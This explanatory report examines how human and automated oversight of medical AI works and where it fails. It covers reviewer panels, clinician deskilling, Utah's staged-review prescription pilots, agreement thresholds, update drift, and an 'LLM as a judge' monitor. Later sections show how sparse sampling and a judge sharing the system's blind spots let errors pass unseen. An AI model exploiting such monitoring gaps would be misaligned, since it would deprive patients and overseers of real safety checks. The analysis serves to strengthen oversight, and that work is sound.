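A panel's usefulness depends on its voting rule. Suppose three sceptical reviewers like the one in the opening example vote independently. A majority vote would accept 35% of the right advice and 3% of the wrong advice, making the panel more cautious than each of its members. If one vote in favour were enough to accept the advice, the panel would accept 78% of the right advice and 27% of the wrong advice.

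The table compares these rules, applied to the same 100 recommendations, with a further test that is correct 95% of the time.

| Procedure | Right advice accepted, out of 60 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One sceptical reviewer | 24 | 4 |
| Three sceptical reviewers, majority vote | 21 | 1 |
| Three sceptical reviewers, one supporter enough | 47 | 11 |
| Test only what one sceptical reviewer accepts | 23 | 0 |
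| Test everything | 57 | 2 |

The figures for panels are optimistic because doctors share training and will often object to the same recommendation for the same reason. If all three members always voted alike, the panel would do no better than one reviewer. Discussion can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. At Cedars-Sinai, more than half of the disagreements needed a third reviewer, which suggests that panels will often struggle with surprising advice.

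None of the experiments described here compared a panel with a confirmatory test, but when a test can check the finding, the arithmetic is strongly in favour of using it. The arithmetic also shows the danger of letting a sceptical reviewer decide which patients are tested. In both the German breast screening study and the Taiwanese trial of a model for detecting weak hearts, doctors did not follow up most alerts with a test. If the test is safe and cheap enough, the hospital should order it automatically and leave the doctor to interpret the result.

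Another procedure is to decide in advance which cases need a human. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays showing a severe form of lung failure, found that the model did better on easy images and physicians on difficult ones. Having the model read first and pass uncertain cases to physicians worked better than using either the model or the physicians alone. Agarwal and colleagues likewise concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction.

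That approach suits routine cases but gives little protection when the model is confident and wrong. For novel advice, a hospital could also require a test whenever the model's advice differs from the doctor's recorded opinion, or human review when no test exists. Treatments have no such confirmatory test, so hospitals have to rely more on review, even though treatments are where the evidence is weakest that reviewers can recognise good novel advice.

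### Loss of skill

Review also depends on clinicians keeping the skills to judge without the model. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for signs of decline in these skills at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

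Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop is large, about a fifth of the original rate, and it appeared within a few months among 19 experienced doctors. If it reflects a real loss of skill, doctors whose software fails could miss adenomas they would once have found.

The study is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use or avoid the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts. Doctors might also have kept their skills but paid less attention when the software was off.

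The study also measured how well doctors find adenomas rather than how well they review advice. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is likely to be worse at noticing what the software missed, but the effect on how she reviews novel advice is harder to predict. If she is less confident, she might accept more of the model's correct but unexpected recommendations, and she would have less basis for rejecting the wrong ones.

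Junior clinicians may be at greater risk because they could start relying on a model before they have learned to work without it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, they interacted less with the evidence behind the model's advice than senior clinicians did, and used it mainly to organise their own analysis. That may help them learn, or it may keep them from developing a habit of checking. The study was too small and short to determine which, with only sixteen clinicians over a few sessions.

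A hospital could monitor the problem by switching the model off for a random sample of cases and comparing its doctors' results over several years. Having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the advice would give them regular practice and provide similar information at lower cost. Where physician review is the main safeguard, as it was when Utah first allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions, the hospital or regulator should also occasionally insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

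## Systems in use under staged physician review

Utah is testing how far physician review can be reduced once a system is in use. It uses staged release, which reduces human review step by step as the model meets set conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree not to enforce particular state rules against a company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, while the office collects evidence on whether the rules should change. In October 2025 it signed such an agreement with Doctronic, whose system uses language models to talk with patients about their health. The system began handling renewals of existing prescriptions in January 2026.

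Prescription renewals are among the least novel recommendations in medicine. But the state still had to decide how much evidence would justify taking the doctor out of the decision, and a hospital would face the same question with a system that gives more surprising advice.

### The Doctronic contract

Doctronic's proposal describes how its software renews prescriptions. The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the details with Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply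 for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the request to a physician, who decides. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The approved list had about 190 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners.

Review has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The contract makes the agreement rate between the software and physicians a benchmark but sets no target for it.

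Some press reports described the 250 as a count for each class of drug. The signed contract set the number at 250 patients in total, but the state has since changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (a sedative used in headache pills) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats).

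### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, for patients who already take them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy, among other things.

Nolla Health's app writes first prescriptions as well as renewals. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the app scores their acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the contract, adds that two physicians review each prescription in the first phase. Nolla can't move past that phase if the app misses any "hard stops", cases it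 has to pass to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Starts and renews acne creams and gels |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
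| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement rate required | No figure in the signed contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Of these systems, only Nolla's chooses a treatment, and it has the lowest threshold and the fewest cases. Both are defensible because the worst likely result is sore skin. Its list of treatments is also short, so it can recommend little that would surprise a dermatologist.

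### What the case counts can rule out

If 250 Doctronic cases pass without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 1.2% by the rule of three. If the next 1,000 cases are also free of serious harm, the bound falls to about 0.24%. For a service that handles 10,000 renewals a year, the first bound allows up to 120 serious harms a year and the second up to 24.

Harm is the wrong measure in the first phase, however, because a physician can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the patient. A record without harm shows that the software and the physician are safe together. To assess the software alone, the state would have to count the software's proposed renewals that would have caused serious harm if nobody had intervened. The count will also miss slow harms, such as kidney damage in a patient whose blood tests nobody repeated.

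The switch to counting by medication group is an improvement. The original list sorts drugs into nine classes. If the first 250 patients had been divided evenly among them, each class would have had about 28, and a clean record would have left an upper bound of about 10% for each. The class that contains the blood thinners has only five drugs, so it might have had far fewer than 28 patients. If the new groups match those classes, a clean record over 250 patients in each group gives that group an upper bound of 1.2%.

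The monthly samples in the third phase will detect only common problems. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error among them. Physicians who check 5% of renewals have a 5% chance of seeing that month's error. After a year and 12 such errors, there is about a 54% chance that they have seen none. Complaints from patients and pharmacists may reveal an error sooner, but only if somebody connects the harm with the renewal.

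### Evidence from before the pilot

Doctronic's proposal relied on a study that compared its system with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care visits. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed state officials. The founders co-authored the study.

The software's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans were consistent in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and preferred the software's answer in 36.1% of them (about 34 of 95). In the rest, the clinician did better or the two were equally good. This suggests that the software's disagreements were often reasonable, though an expert's preference doesn't establish which diagnosis was right.

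The comparison provides very little evidence about novel treatment. Plans differed in only 0.8% of cases, or four patients, so at least 91 of the 95 disagreements about diagnosis led to much the same treatment. This is unsurprising in urgent care, where a patient may get the same advice for a cold as for a mild sinus infection. The visits also concerned new complaints, whereas the pilot tests whether the software can detect when an existing prescription is no longer suitable.

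### Five months of renewals

Utah published the pilot's first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the others were overly cautious.

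| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software proposed renewal | 66 | 6 |
| Software escalated the request | 19 | 9 |

The overall agreement rate was about 85%. Proposed renewals, which matter most for safety, would have failed both Legion's 98% threshold and Nolla's 95% threshold.

Doctronic had a second physician review the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review suggests that many of the objections reflected personal preference. But it could only raise the approval rate, because no second physician reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first had approved. If second physicians had also reviewed those and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only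 about 83% of the proposed renewals.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample of cases, judging each from the information the software had gathered. If the software had not asked about a recent hospital stay, the physician might have approved the renewal without knowing about it. The true rate of unsuitable renewals could therefore be higher than the rate of disagreement suggests, even without automation bias. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make renewals conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. Giving that record to the reviewing physicians but not to the software, for a random sample of cases, would show how often it changed the physicians' decisions.

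The nine escalations that physicians thought unnecessary are the closest the pilot comes to unexpected advice. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. State officials say they are in no hurry for the system to become less cautious. They are right to wait, because nobody has reported whether any of those patients had a problem. Where the software requested a blood test, for example, someone could do the test and find out. Tuning the software to match the physicians without checking could remove some of its most useful warnings.

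After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the status report on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The report adds that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, though officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The officials did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

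### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes their warning that patients who keep renewing without assessment could stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

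The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was operating at the normal standard of care. It also states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

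That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's worry about later phases, when patients will get their drugs before any physician review. The contract also sets no agreement rate, which weakens the promise to cancel. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board's chair to express concern about the pilot and ask the board to press for strong safeguards.

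The office and the board have since set up a joint working group. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The 12-month contract expired in October 2026, and any continuation needs a new decision from the office.

### The expansion of October 2026

On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, Nolla and two others. August AI will renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have also signed agreements with the state.

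Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that, as part of the expansion, new proposals must now pass clinical and technical checks by outside evaluators whom the office has approved. For pilots like Nolla's, which diagnose as well as treat, outside auditors will read anonymised records of the software's decisions and test its safeguards. Companies running those pilots must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

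These changes address much of what was weak in the first pilot, whose published results came from the company's own doctors. How much the changes help will depend on what the auditors check. If they verify only the agreement rates, the audit will show little about whether the model or the doctors were right.

### Agreement thresholds and novel advice

An agreement threshold counts every novel recommendation as a failure, because by definition a competent clinician would not have proposed it. Suppose one system always does what the physicians do, including their mistakes, and another does the same in 95% of cases but makes a better recommendation in the other 5%. The first scores 100% and passes Legion's test, while the second scores 95% and fails.

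Testing for agreement with physicians is acceptable for renewals, where the aim is to do what a careful physician would do. But passing gives little evidence about whether the system's recommendations are sound when they differ from physicians'. Legion's system must agree with physicians on over 98% of 250 requests and then on over 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Even if all 13 disagreements turned out well, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among disagreements would be about 21%.

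Chance also affects the measured agreement rate. A system whose true rate is 97% has about a 13% chance of scoring over 98% on its first 250 requests.

A staged release for a system that gives novel advice would need two records, one for the kinds of advice on which physicians and the system nearly always agree and one for novel advice. Physicians could gradually stop reviewing the familiar advice and go on reviewing or testing the novel advice until enough of it had proved right. But once physicians stop deciding cases for themselves, nobody can see which recommendations they would have disagreed with. A hospital could estimate how likely a clinician would be to make the same choice, as Qin and colleagues did for cancer treatments, and send a physician every recommendation that scores low. It could check the estimate by having physicians decide a random sample of cases without seeing the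 system's answer.

### Drift and updates

A system can pass every stage and get worse later. A renewal service could drift when guidelines change, or when older patients with several illnesses replace the healthier people who signed up first. Staff can watch for this by tracking the patients and their answers, the share of requests the software approves, and patients' health. Changes in health matter most but take longest to show, while the others appear at once.

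A monthly sample is slow to reveal a decline. If physicians check 75 renewals a month and the agreement rate falls from 98% to 95%, the expected number of disagreements rises from 1.5 to 3.75. Even without a decline, about 7% of months would have four or more disagreements. Pooling several months of data makes a decline easier to detect, but patients use the worse system in the meantime.

Updates can change a system abruptly. Under Doctronic's proposal, the company would regularly update its system and train it on clinical outcomes, yet patients would count toward each review phase regardless of which version served them. In commentary quoted by TechTarget, the health policy researcher Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received.

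Testing every update from the beginning would take a lot of work. The team can instead run the old and new versions on the same stored requests and have physicians review only the cases in which the answer changes. If an update changes 2% of 5,000 answers, physicians have 100 cases to read. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the team should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change by chance. This method can't test new questions that the updated system might ask a patient, because the stored records contain no replies to them.

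### Predictions that change the outcomes

Monitoring outcomes can also mislead because people act on a model's predictions. Their actions can make useful alerts look like false alarms and make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, shows that using a model can harm patients without its measured accuracy falling.

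Suppose a model marks 100 patients as high risk and 100 as low risk. With intensive treatment, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would die. Doctors take the high-risk label to mean that intensive treatment is futile, so they stop offering it to the high-risk patients, and 70 of those patients die.

| | Before doctors used the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among high-risk patients | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
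| Deaths among low-risk patients | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Using the model has led to 30 additional deaths, yet it now appears better at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive. A monitoring team that watched only the AUROC would report an improvement. Checking calibration would reveal a change here, because more high-risk patients die than the model predicted. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that good calibration both before and after release does not prove that a model is useful, since it can mean that the same share of patients die as before.

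If doctors at first doubted a high-risk label and the patients then died, the deaths would seem to prove the model right. Testing whether the model helps requires comparing patients whose doctors saw the prediction with similar patients whose doctors did not. After release, a hospital could keep hiding the output from doctors for a small random group of patients, as long as it is still uncertain whether the model helps.

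### AI judges

Physicians cannot read every conversation once a service has thousands of users a day. Doctronic's proposal therefore includes an "LLM as a judge", a language model that reviews all interactions for quality and safety.

Having a judge flag renewals for review can help physicians find more errors while reading fewer cases. Suppose 20 of 10,000 renewals contain a serious error, and the judge flags 70% of those and 2% of the sound renewals. Physicians who read the 214 flagged cases will find 14 errors. If they read 500 random cases instead, they will find one on average.

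But the 70% is an assumption that the hospital or company has to measure. If the judge shared the system's gaps and caught only 20% of the errors, physicians would find four and might conclude that the service was very safe. Reading a few hundred unflagged cases would not reveal the problem, because errors would still be rare among them. Planting known errors works better, as it does for checking physicians. The planted errors should include some that physicians found in the system's real output.

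Novel advice is harder for a judge to evaluate. Under the proposal, real-time monitoring would identify responses that deviate from medical guidelines. That suits a renewal service, which should stay within the guidelines. If a system is meant to make discoveries, a case the judge flags should go to a physician or a test, and should not count as an error until someone has determined whether the response was correct.

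### What the law requires

In the United States, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise clinicians. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so a model like PANDA would count as a device even if clinicians could review the basis for its recommendations.

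An opaque model has trouble passing this test, especially when its advice is novel and the clinician has no reasons of her own to rely on. The FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support, published in January 2026, keeps the test but relaxes some other limits. For example, the agency does not plan to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The agency advises developers to describe the software's logic, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language. Such a description resembles the institutional explanations that Theunissen and Browning favour, and like them it does not explain any single recommendation.

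The exemption covers advice to clinicians, so it does not fit a system that deals directly with patients and eventually acts alone. Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. So for now, the contracts with the state are the main check on these pilots.

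The FDA lets developers of regulated devices plan updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. This suits retraining on new data or adapting to a new scanner, but a change that gives the device a new purpose normally needs a new application. It is less clear how the procedure handles an update that keeps the same purpose but makes the model's recommendations differ from doctors' decisions more often, so developers should report the rate of disagreement with each update.

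The European Union's AI Act classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk and requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The Act does not require a person to approve every output, so a scheme like Utah's third phase could comply in principle. It also does not require developers to report how often a model was right when clinicians disagreed with it, which an overseer would need to know before overriding a surprising recommendation.

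These duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.
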